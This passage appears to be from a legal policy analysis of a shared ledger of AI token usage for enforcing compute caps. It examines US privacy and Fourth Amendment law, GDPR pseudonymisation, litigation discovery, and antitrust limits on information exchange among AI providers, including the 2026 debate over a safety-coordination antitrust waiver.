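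Government warrants also suggest that the Act covers chatbots. In 2025 a Homeland Security agent applied for a warrant to identify a ChatGPT user, citing the Act's provisions on both contents and customer records. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession that the Act applies, but admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an email warrant. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI. Lawyers on the panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both of the Act's categories.

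The Act protects contents held by a remote computing service only if the company may not look at them for any purpose other than storage and processing. Some developers also use conversations to train models, and could object that they don't meet this condition. This objection could weaken the protection of prompts, but it hardly affects usage records, because the ban on giving customer records to the government contains no such condition. The requirement to serve the public matters more, because a developer that offered a powerful model only to a handful of chosen partners might fall outside the Act for that model.

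Resale leaves another gap. Cloud P bills the firm for 30 billion tokens, so the firm is P's customer. P may give A a breakdown by customer, since A is a private company. But the ban on telling the government covers information about a customer "of such service", and A could argue that the ban does not cover the firm's information because A's customer was P. A contract between P and A could forbid A to pass the breakdown on.

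Gateways carry prompts and replies for the public, so they look much like developers under the Act. Payment companies don't carry prompts or replies, and a record showing only that the firm paid developer B is probably outside the Act. Ramp's software for importing token counts from its clients' accounts is harder to classify, because it also processes data for customers over a network.

Being covered by the Act can also expose customers' data. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the same two definitions determine which companies are subject to other powers, including Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A developer that claims to meet one of these definitions to keep its customers' records from a regulator may be conceding that it has to assist an intelligence agency.

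### Constitutional limits on bulk demands

Congress could remove the statutory obstacle by ordering all four providers to report, but the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would limit what Congress could demand. The firm that the records describe might invoke the amendment, and so might each provider, as the owner of its records.

The third-party doctrine is an obstacle to the firm's argument. Under this doctrine, people lose their constitutional claim to privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court applied it to let investigators obtain a customer's bank records, and found that a law requiring banks to keep the records gave the customer no additional right. In 1979, the Court applied it to the phone numbers a subscriber had dialled.

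*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited what police can obtain from companies without a warrant. Police had obtained a suspect's phone-location records from his wireless carriers without one. The Court held that this was a search because such records reveal where a person goes at all hours and because a phone produces them whether or not its owner wants to share them.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended this in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a bank robbery in Virginia, police used a warrant to make Google identify phones near the bank. Google first sent location data without names for 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine, and then to three, whose names Google supplied. Six justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search, although it covered only about two hours and the users had switched on the location service themselves. The Court left a lower court to decide whether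 the warrant was valid.

Prompts now have a strong claim to protection. The majority compared location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. It added that people don't give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone, and asking a chatbot a question is now one of those things. In May, before the decision, the Congressional Research Service had found no federal ruling on chat histories.

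Usage records are closer to the bank records and phone numbers that the Court continued to distinguish from location data. A company's daily token count reveals little about anyone's private life, and the provider creates it for billing. A person's record could reveal more, such as that they used a mental-health chatbot at three in the morning on most nights in March. The Court also rejected the argument that the government may freely take a small amount of protected data. If courts decided that usage records were protected, a daily total would not be exempt merely because it was small.

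Pooling records could change how the law treats them. The majority was troubled by a database that covers everyone and lets officials reconstruct the past at the click of a button. A government ledger of every account at every provider would do both, even if each entry were unremarkable on its own. Those concerns would be much weaker for a ledger of a few hundred large companies. Replacing names with codes would probably not resolve them for the wider ledger, since Google's first batch of data in *Chatrie* had no names either.

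Two other lines of argument could give different results. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but would ask whether the records are the customer's own "papers" or "effects". Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Chatrie the Shrinking Third Party Doctrine* (2026) describes this approach as grounded in property law and statutes. A provider's billing ledger seems less like the customer's property than a diary of the customer's movements would. The Perkins Coie panel warned that privacy claims could weaken when data pass through layers of agents and plug-ins, because many companies can see the data. A request that goes through a gateway and cloud P to developer A's model already has this problem.

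Providers have rights of their own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, because a hotel that refused risked criminal punishment without first being able to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker. The Court didn't object to the duty to keep the registers. It also declined to treat hotels as one of the few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing, where inspectors have wider powers. AI providers would be hard to place in that group while they lack a comparable history of regulation.

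Bank reporting is the best precedent for a government ledger. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The banks had taken part in those transactions, and the Court found the required information reasonable. It also said that corporations cannot claim the same privacy as individuals. Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, wrote that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

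A New York City ordinance required Airbnb and similar sites to send the city a monthly list of all their local hosts, with names, addresses and earnings. In January 2019 a federal judge blocked it, finding that it probably violated the companies' Fourth Amendment rights. The city had demanded data on every host without suspicion of any of them and without a review beforehand. Airbnb and the city later settled on narrower reporting.

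A ledger with a floor of 5 billion tokens a day looks more like the bank rules than the Airbnb ordinance. It would cover only unusually large customers, most of them companies, and ask for a few fields that providers already hold for billing. Letting providers challenge the demand before penalties apply would satisfy *Patel*. If the agency lowered the floor to zero to catch customers who split their use over many accounts, it would be collecting records on every customer, and its legal position would be much weaker. None of these cases concerned AI use, so this is a forecast of how courts would extend them.

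### Duties under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identified or identifiable people. It applies to transfers to both private companies and public bodies, so providers need a justification for sharing this information whether the recipient is a trustee or an agency.

The duties depend on a company's role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. When the firm's Irish subsidiary sends developer A prompts containing its own customers' details, the subsidiary is normally the controller and A its processor. A cannot share those prompts with a keeper on its own initiative. If it did, it would become a controller for that purpose and would have to justify the use itself. A is usually already a controller for account and billing records, so it has more freedom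 with usage records than with content.

A provider using that freedom still needs a legal basis. Consent is one, but it suits a cap poorly because people can withdraw it. A provider might instead rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of the people concerned. Exchanging identifiers of accounts that appear to belong to one fraud ring has a reasonable chance of passing this test, much better than a daily feed on every user in case one of them exceeds a limit. A duty imposed by EU or national law would be the firmest basis for a cap. An American statute doesn't count, so a provider subject to one would need another basis for its European users, and would have to meet the separate rules on sending data abroad.

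Under purpose limitation, a company that collected data for one purpose may not freely reuse them for another. Provider A collected its token counts to bill customers and plan capacity. Before sending them to a ledger, it must consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, what users would expect, and how the reuse could affect them. Sharing the counts for a quarterly statistic without names is easy to justify, but sharing them to enforce a cap that could cut a person off from every provider at once is hard to justify unless a law provides for it.

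Data minimisation limits each entry to what the purpose requires. To support a cap, a provider could send one number per customer per day and leave out the time of each request. The keeper only needs to know whether a customer is over or under the cap, so a system that shows it the four providers' figures reveals more than necessary. A regulator could then press for a less revealing design, if there is one that works at an acceptable cost.

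European courts also limit bulk collection by the state. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the EU's data retention directive in 2014, and ruled in 2016 that governments may not require telecoms companies to keep everyone's traffic and location records to fight crime. Those cases concerned phone and internet records, which reveal much more than token counts, but the rulings still suggest that a European government ledger would need a defined group of customers, a short storage period and independent control over access.

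### Coded records after EDPS v SRB

Providers could replace names with codes and keep the key to themselves. Lawyers call such data pseudonymised. A ruling in September 2025 addressed whether the data are still personal data when held by someone without the key.

The case began with the collapse of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that winds up failing banks, was deciding whether former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation. It invited their comments and passed some of them, with codes in place of names, to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the Board had never told them it would share their comments with an outside company. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them.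 A lower court annulled the Supervisor's decision in 2023, and the Supervisor appealed.

The Court of Justice ruled for the Supervisor, but on grounds that help companies receiving coded data. According to Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*, whether coded data are personal data for a recipient depends on whether it could identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. But eucrim explains that the sender's duty to inform people arises when it collects the data, and depends on what the sender knows. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) concludes that a company that collects, codes and shares data remains bound by data protection law. The case arose under the regulation for EU bodies, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

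For the ledger, this means A must tell its individual users that a keeper will receive data about them, whatever form the code takes. The keeper may have no duties under the GDPR if it cannot find out who those users are. In that case, it would not have to answer requests from millions of people to see or erase their entries.

A ledger makes this hard because every provider must use the same code for the same customer. Suppose A and P both run each user's email address through the same public formula and send the keeper the result. The keeper can add up the two entries, but it can also run a list of known addresses through the formula and easily identify people whose codes match. The providers could prevent this by mixing in a secret that the keeper never learns. Even then, a distinctive pattern of use might identify someone.

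The same file could be personal data when a regulator holds it but not when a trustee does, because the keeper's legal powers matter as much as the mathematics it uses. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court of Justice held that a website operator could be holding personal data if it had legal means of getting the access provider's help to identify a visitor. A government agency that can order A to name the person behind a code is in much the same situation. A trustee that has no such power, and whose contract forbids it to try, has a stronger case that its entries are anonymous.

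A cap also makes the trustee's claim harder to defend. When a customer's total passes the limit, the keeper sends the customer's code back to the providers so they can act, and they know whom it belongs to. If the customer is a person, that message is personal data for the providers, and they need a legal basis for cutting off the service.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR. Under the proposal, data would not become personal for their holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. A keeper that reports codes back to providers is in a position close to that holder's. In February 2026 the Supervisor and the board of national data protection authorities urged lawmakers to drop the change, arguing that it goes beyond the court's rulings and narrows the protection. The amendment has no effect unless the European Parliament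 and the member states' governments adopt it, so a keeper would be unwise to base its design on it.

### Company totals, sole traders and consumers

A ledger that holds only company totals would avoid most of these European difficulties. The GDPR protects people, and an entry such as "the firm used 40 billion tokens of A's model on October 6" contains no information about any person. Developer A may still process personal data to produce the total, for instance by adding up usage across 2,000 employees' accounts, but it does something similar for billing and would not share data from the individual accounts.

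The US Stored Communications Act restricts providers from giving a US agency a company's total use, just as it does a person's record. The GDPR does not cover company totals. A US ledger of company use would therefore be simplest with a private keeper, while European data protection law would not prevent either a private or a government keeper from holding one. Trade secrets are a separate obstacle in both the US and Europe.

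A sole trader has no separate company, so if a translator in Lyon works under her own name, her business's daily token count shows how much she worked. A company named after its owner can raise the same problem, since the Court of Justice has accepted that a company may claim data protection when its official name identifies a person. A one-person company with a neutral name is a harder case because the entry names only a legal entity, but anyone who looks it up in a public register will find its only director and learn about that person's working day.

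Matching accounts brings individuals into a ledger that was meant to exclude them. The firm's dozen employees who signed up with their own email addresses appear as consumers in A's records. To add their use to the firm's, A or the keeper would have to find out where they work, which means collecting new personal information for a purpose they were never told about. Leaving them out would make the ledger only slightly less accurate, because a dozen people typing prompts use a tiny fraction of 140 billion tokens. Their accounts would matter only if the firm ran automated work through them.

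A reporting floor would keep almost all sole traders and consumers out of the ledger, but it would also miss anyone who splits heavy use across many small accounts, as Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba did. The keeper could find such customers only by examining small accounts, which the law makes difficult. Each provider's fraud investigators can already see that provider's accounts, so it is probably better to leave the search to them and let them share identifiers when they find something suspicious.

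California gives its residents some similar rights, including a right to stop businesses from selling their data. Its law has exceptions for legal duties and security, so it would burden a commercial keeper of consumer records more than it would burden a regulator's reporting scheme.

### Later demands for stored records

Even a lawful ledger can later be used for purposes nobody had in mind when it began. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had deleted themselves. OpenAI had told users it normally removed such conversations within 30 days. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and many business customers who reached the models through its API, although none of them was a party to the lawsuit. The duty to keep new logs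 ended in September 2025.

In November 2025 the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations, after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

These orders concerned content, which a ledger wouldn't hold, but usage records have less protection in a lawsuit. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* notes that the Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from disclosing contents but allows them to give customer records to any private party. A company in a patent dispute could ask for a rival's token counts to show when a project began. It might not know which provider to ask first, but if there were a ledger, it could send a single subpoena to whoever kept it.

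Demand for a database can grow quickly once investigators learn that it exists, as it did for Google's location data. According to the Supreme Court, Google received its first warrant for all phones in an area in 2016, then 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Pfefferkorn reports that such warrants eventually made up over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States.

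AI companies may face the same trend. The Homeland Security warrant to OpenAI used a prompt to identify a person. The suspect had told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The government used that prompt and the model's reply to make OpenAI find his account. Pfefferkorn observes that a company able to do this could presumably also list every account that had entered a given prompt. A ledger has no prompts to search, but an agency could ask its keeper for every customer whose use of a certain model jumped in a given week.

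Storing a European ledger in Europe only partly protects it from US disclosure orders. Since 2018 the Stored Communications Act has required providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their control wherever they store it. If a trustee in Frankfurt rented its servers from an American cloud company, the order could go to that company instead of the trustee.

Deleting entries every day would help against most demands, but the *Times* case shows that a court can suspend deletion. Google adopted a more durable protection in July 2025, when it moved location histories from its servers to users' devices. It has since told the Court that it can no longer respond to warrants for that data.

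## What antitrust law lets competitors learn from a pool

The Stored Communications Act lets developer A send the firm's daily token count to a private keeper. It would also let A send the count to developer B, because B is a private company too. Antitrust law is the main obstacle to sending it to B. It is also relevant to sending the count to the keeper, because a keeper that collects figures from A, B, P and Q could pass each supplier's figures to the others.

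### Why usage volumes are sensitive

Developers sell tokens, so a developer's token count measures its output. A breakdown by customer shows who buys from the developer and how much. Anyone who has both the developer's count and the pooled total can work out its market share.

Suppose the keeper sends the firm's total of 140 billion tokens a day back to all four suppliers. Developer B can subtract its own 50 billion and learn that its rivals sell the firm 90 billion. Knowing that the firm has alternatives, B might offer a discount to win more of its business. For another customer, however, the total might equal B's own figure, and B would learn that this customer buys from nobody else. B could then refuse a discount with little fear of losing the account, so sharing the total can affect prices even though it contains none.

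Competitors can also use volumes to work out prices. Anthropic's metered sales were about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026. If a rival learned that Anthropic had processed, say, 20,000 trillion tokens for its metered customers in that period, it could divide the sales by the tokens to get an average price of about $0.66 per million tokens.

Economists also worry that sharing sales volumes can help companies keep prices high by mutual understanding. These companies need to notice when one of them quietly undercuts the rest, and a jump in that company's sales is the usual sign. Fast, detailed sales figures make undercutting easier to detect and therefore less tempting.

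The European Commission applied this reasoning to tractors in 1992, when it prohibited an information exchange among eight manufacturers that together held nearly nine tenths of the British market. The exchange used vehicle registrations to show each manufacturer its rivals' sales and market shares, by model and by area, but not their prices. The EU's courts upheld the decision because, in such a concentrated market, they found that the figures removed most of the uncertainty about what rivals were doing. The exchange was prohibited even though an outside company ran it. Sales of the most capable AI models are also concentrated in a few companies, so a ledger that showed developers one another's volumes would face a similar objection.

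### How American courts judge an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those that fix prices or divide customers. They judge most others under the rule of reason, asking whether the agreement harms competition in its market and whether its benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

An exchange of information among competitors can be evidence of a secret price-fixing agreement, or it can itself be the unlawful agreement, in which case courts apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that such exchanges can make a market work better, so courts have to look at the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), which involved oil companies that had shared data on employees' pay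 through a consultant, a federal appeals court considered how recent and specific the data were, whether the public could see them, and whether the companies met to discuss them. Sharing a named customer's daily token count would raise concern under the first three factors, because the data are recent, specific and secret.

Two older Supreme Court cases show that a pool's legality depends heavily on what information companies get back. In 1921 the Court ruled against a hardwood association whose members reported their sales, production and stocks in detail. The association circulated the reports among them and urged them to hold down output. Four years later the Court allowed makers of maple flooring to pool their figures, because their association distributed and published averages and past totals that did not reveal any company's current position.

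The best American precedent for a customer ledger comes from the cement trade. In the 1920s a building contractor could lock in a price for all the cement a job required. A dishonest contractor could sign such contracts with several manufacturers, each for the full amount, and then take far more cement than the job needed if the market price rose. No manufacturer could see this from its own books. The manufacturers' association collected the contracts, checked how much cement each job required, and told members about the excess so they could refuse to deliver it. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court found this lawful because it protected the sellers from fraud and they had made no agreement on prices or production.

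The cement association totalled a customer's purchases across competing sellers to enforce a limit, as an AI ledger with a cap would. But that limit came from the contractor's own contracts, which gave it no right to the extra cement, while a firm that wants 140 billion tokens and pays for them honestly has defrauded nobody. The case therefore gives good support to pooling data on accounts that customers opened under false names, but much less to a cap on honest customers.

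The keeper can also be liable. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through an intermediary (the hub) without speaking to one another. A plaintiff usually has to prove a "rim", an understanding among the competitors themselves and not just separate deals with the hub. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight as recipients. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew the others had received the letter and all of them went along with its main terms. Contributors to a ledger would also know that their rivals were joining, so an agreement to share data would be easy to prove. The dispute would be over whether that agreement harmed competition.

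Recent cases on pricing software show how courts now treat pooled data. Guests sued Atlantic City casino hotels for allegedly fixing room rates through shared software, and in July 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived the suit. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court relied on allegations that the hotels supplied current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures, knew that their rivals did the same, and largely followed the software's recommendations. The Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar suit about Las Vegas hotels in August 2025. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) concludes that both rulings depended on whether the software pooled competitors' nonpublic data. Every ledger would fail a test based on pooling alone, but the Third Circuit also relied on what the hotels received from the software and how they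 used it, so a ledger that gives no commercial advice is easier to defend.

### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between companies and "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement. In its Horizontal Guidelines, revised in 2023, the European Commission explains how it applies this to data that companies share directly or through a third party. The Commission treats some exchanges, such as telling a rival one's future prices, as harmful by nature. It judges others by their likely effects, which depend on how concentrated the market is, whether the data are public, aggregated and recent, and how often they are exchanged. The guidelines set no age at which data become harmless.

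European law is stricter than American law about receiving information. EU courts presume that a company that receives a rival's sensitive data and stays in the market will take the data into account, unless the company proves otherwise. If a keeper mistakenly sent B's daily figures to A, A would be wise to object at once and keep a record of the objection.

Enforcement is also growing. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission's acting head of competition said in March 2026 that a large-scale exercise on pricing algorithms was under way, and that the Commission can bring such cases without proving a formal agreement. In February, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating whether hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider.

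Europe has its own precedent for a ledger of customers in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), which concerned a register that Spanish lenders wanted to share so that each could see what an applicant owed elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition, provided that the market is not highly concentrated, the register doesn't identify the lenders, and all lenders can use it on equal terms. An AI ledger could meet the last two conditions by hiding suppliers' names and admitting small providers. The first would be harder to meet, because if only three companies sell the kind of model a customer needs, leaving out their names doesn't hide much.

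### The withdrawn safety zone

American companies used to have numbers to follow. In 1996 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for federal antitrust enforcement, published a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and pay in health care. The agencies promised not to challenge a survey, save in extraordinary circumstances, if it met these conditions:

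- a third party, such as a trade association or a consultant, managed it;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five contributors supplied data for each published figure, and none of them accounted for more than 25% of it;
- nobody who read the results could identify a particular contributor's figures.

The zone was meant for hospitals and doctors, but enforcers and courts often applied its conditions to other industries (Katerberg 2026, *Crying Fowl*). The agencies withdrew the zone in 2023, when a DOJ official called the guidance outdated. The DOJ has since argued in a case about pork producers that aggregating data does not by itself protect an exchange. In February 2026, in a case about frozen potato products, it argued that an exchange can be unlawful even if the data are aggregated, anonymous and historical. In its view, the legality of an exchange depends on whether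 it tends to suppress competition.

The firm's total would have failed the old test anyway. Suppose A reports all 70 billion tokens of its model, including those that cloud P resold, while B reports 50 billion and Q 20 billion. The total then has three contributors, and A accounts for half. If A and P each report what they bill, there are four contributors, and the largest, B, accounts for 36%. Either way, there are too few contributors and the largest has too great a share. A cap also needs day-old figures, which are too recent for the test.

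The safety zone applied to results that went back to the industry, so suppliers could have sent their figures to a keeper even if they failed its test, but the keeper could not safely have sent them the total. An exchange outside the zone could still be lawful under the rule of reason.

### Agri Stats and RealPage

The DOJ's settlement with Agri Stats, a meat-industry consultant, is now the most detailed indication of what the department will accept. Agri Stats collects prices, output and costs from companies that process chicken, turkey and pork. Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant* describes how Agri Stats took the data directly from processors' accounting systems, standardised them and returned them to the processors in detailed reports and in meetings. Restaurants, grocers and other buyers couldn't get the reports. The DOJ sued in September 2023, and six states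 joined. They claimed that the exchange itself violated the Sherman Act and that they didn't have to prove a separate agreement to fix prices.

The parties announced a settlement on May 7, 2026, in which Agri Stats admitted nothing. Clough (2026) reported on September 11, in *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*, that a federal court in Minnesota had given the settlement final approval.

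Under the terms Katerberg describes, Agri Stats must stop giving processors its sales reports and any nonpublic price data that only processors can get. It may no longer report production, costs or labor for a single company or plant. The data in its reports must be at least 45 days old on average, or at least 90 days old where they reflect certain production decisions. Each figure must combine data from at least three contributors, and in general none may supply more than 70% of the data.

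To prevent less obvious leaks, other terms bar Agri Stats from ranking contributors or using markers that reveal how many of them supplied data for a figure, according to Mondaq. The company must sell its reports to any interested buyer in the United States, for no more than the average price it charges processors with a single plant. A monitor whom the DOJ selects and the court appoints will oversee the company for seven years. Agri Stats will also pay the states $350,000.

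| Condition | Withdrawn safety zone | Agri Stats settlement | Daily total for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | More than 3 months | 45 days on average, 90 for certain production data | 1 day |
| Contributors per figure | At least 5 | At least 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Largest contributor's share | At most 25% | Generally at most 70% | 50% or 36% |
| Access for buyers | Not required | Required, on fair terms | Depends on the ledger's rules |

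The settlement looks more lenient than the old zone on the number of contributors, and it does much less to stop a contributor from estimating a rival's figure by subtracting its own from the total. Suppose three developers supply 70, 29 and 1 billion tokens, for a total of 100 billion. The second developer subtracts its 29 billion and gets 71 billion, which is close to the first developer's figure. Under the old zone, a contributor with 25% of the total would have been left with 75% spread over at least four others, and could not have told how much belonged to any one of them. A ledger's designers would do better to keep the old limits on contributors and shares, even though no agency requires them now.

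The settlement also binds only Agri Stats, so another court could reject an exchange that met all its terms or accept one that met none. But a company that follows those terms can at least cite a recent arrangement that the DOJ considered enough to protect competition in a concentrated industry.

Quarterly statistics on AI use could easily meet the timing rules. If a keeper published the total for July, August and September on October 1, the average daily figure would be about 46 days old, just over the minimum. Waiting until January would make every figure at least 90 days old, which would also satisfy the withdrawn safety zone. A daily cap needs more recent figures, so showing suppliers the total it is based on would carry more legal risk.

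The DOJ's case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, shows that the DOJ can ask for much older data. The DOJ claimed that the software used nonpublic lease data from competing landlords to set each landlord's rents. In a settlement the DOJ proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' nonpublic data when the software calculates a rent, and to train its models on nonpublic data only if it is at least 12 months old. Some landlords also settled. Legal 500 reports that a decree proposed in September 2026 would forbid the landlord Pinnacle from using pricing software that relies on its rivals' sensitive data and from sharing sensitive data with them.

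RealPage's customers saw recommendations that the software had calculated from one another's rents, without necessarily seeing the rents themselves. So removing names and raw figures from a ledger is not enough if the keeper also sells advice. A keeper that used the pool to tell developer B what price the firm would accept would repeat the conduct in the RealPage case.

### Sending figures in one direction

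Agri Stats gave competitors reports that drew on the pool, while RealPage and the casino software gave them recommended prices that did. None of these cases involved an intermediary that collected data from competitors and gave them nothing back. The theory of harm depends on what competitors receive. If two competitors send their figures to a keeper and hear nothing further, neither learns anything that could change its prices, output or choice of customers.

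When Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division, announced the Agri Stats settlement, he called it a red flag when companies consider information too sensitive for the wider market but share it with their closest competitors, according to Mondaq. A one-way ledger avoids this because contributors withhold their figures from both rivals and the public, and share them only with an outsider that has no products to sell.

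This reasoning is sound, but suppliers rarely just send information to a working ledger without receiving any back. If the ledger enforces a cap, they must eventually learn when a customer has passed it, and even that reveals something about their rivals' sales. Developer B sells the firm 50 billion tokens a day, so when B learns that the firm has passed a cap of 100 billion, it can infer that its rivals' combined sales to the firm exceed 50 billion.

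B can learn much more from repeated answers. Suppose its rivals' sales stay at 90 billion while its own vary. If B sells 15 billion one day, the total is 105 billion and the answer is "over", so B knows that its rivals sell more than 85 billion. If it sells 5 billion another day, the total is 95 billion and the answer is "under", so B now knows that their sales are between 85 and 95 billion. Most customers are well below the cap, and B would learn only that about them. The leak mainly affects the largest customers, which are also the ones developers compete for hardest.

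The keeper could reduce the leak by warning the customer first. The customer would have a few days to cut its total by 40 billion tokens, from whichever suppliers it chose. B might see its sales fall, but it wouldn't know whether the customer had reached the cap or preferred another model. The keeper would contact the suppliers only if the customer ignored the warning.

The antitrust risk also depends on who runs the keeper. If B's head of sales sat on the keeper's board and had access to the records, A's figures would reach a rival as soon as A sent them. The Commission's guidelines mention ways to limit this risk, including independent trustees and "clean teams", which are staff who handle sensitive data and have no part in commercial decisions.

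Public statistics are the opposite case, because results reach competitors and everyone else at the same time. The flooring makers' openness helped their case in 1925, and the Agri Stats settlement requires access for buyers for much the same reason. But if two developers have nearly all the sales in a category, each can work out the other's volume from the published total. The keeper would have to merge such a category with another or leave it out.

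### The agreement to enforce a cap

The cap could be challenged even if the ledger were perfectly one-way and no provider ever saw another's figures. If A, B, P and Q agree that none of them will sell to a customer above 100 billion tokens a day, they have agreed to limit what they sell, and a court could treat that as a restriction of output. Holland & Knight sees the same risk in agreements to slow AI development. Cutting off a customer together also resembles a boycott.

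Safety is a weak defence in such a case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. It held that under the rule of reason, courts weigh a restraint's effects on competition and leave other policy goals to Congress. Suppliers therefore could not defend a cap simply by showing that less AI use was safer. They would need to show that the cap improved competition, which seems hard.

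A cap set by law avoids most of this difficulty, because providers that obey a statute or a valid regulation have not agreed with one another to restrict sales. A provider can also set a limit if it decides alone. But limits set separately allow the firm to use up to four times the intended amount, so a voluntary cap can work across providers only if they coordinate, and that coordination exposes them to antitrust claims.

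### The dispute over safety cooperation in 2026

AI companies' wish to coordinate on safety became a political issue in September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing developers could coordinate on safety measures. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies responded that a waiver could strengthen the largest developers. The request may have broadened later, as Koenig (2026) reported on October 7 in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

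By contrast, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit. He compared this work to airlines' cooperation on safety. The two positions may conflict less than they seem to, since companies can exchange safety findings without agreeing to slow down.

Antitrust officials had been uneasy about such cooperation for months. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026), Assefi said he wanted a strong American AI industry but didn't want companies to break the rules on sharing information. By September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was saying he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He suspected that the companies wanted both regulation and an exemption to keep out challengers.

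Other officials saw no need for an exemption because they thought the law already allowed genuine safety work. An analysis on Mondaq collects their statements. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the DOJ's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any leading developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI.

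Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this kind of reassurance isn't enough. The article is by people who advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject and support the bill. According to the article, company lawyers can't tell researchers with confidence what they may discuss with a rival, so the researchers don't contact each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, have been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. The article also acknowledges that rivalry may limit cooperation. It is hard to know how much antitrust law contributes, because a company that doesn't want to help its competitors can cite fear of lawsuits as the reason.

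On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to Legal 500, they claim that the four companies unlawfully agreed to slow AI development, and cite Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' public support for it. Public statements alone may not prove an agreement. But private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, and no statement by Woodward or Ferguson prevents them from suing.

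### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a narrow antitrust exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk, including theft or distillation of American models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and AI that dangerously improves itself. Companies could exchange information about these risks if they acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, development or use of AI if they notified the DOJ in writing beforehand.

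A company that relied on the bill's exemption would have to prove that it qualified, and a company that received information would need internal controls against using it for anything else. The DOJ could ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) states that price-fixing, market division and boycotts would remain illegal. The bill is less clear, because it preserves those prohibitions explicitly only for the exchange of information, not for agreements that limit AI. A related amendment by Representative Bob Latta, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, would have sent the notices to the FTC as well.

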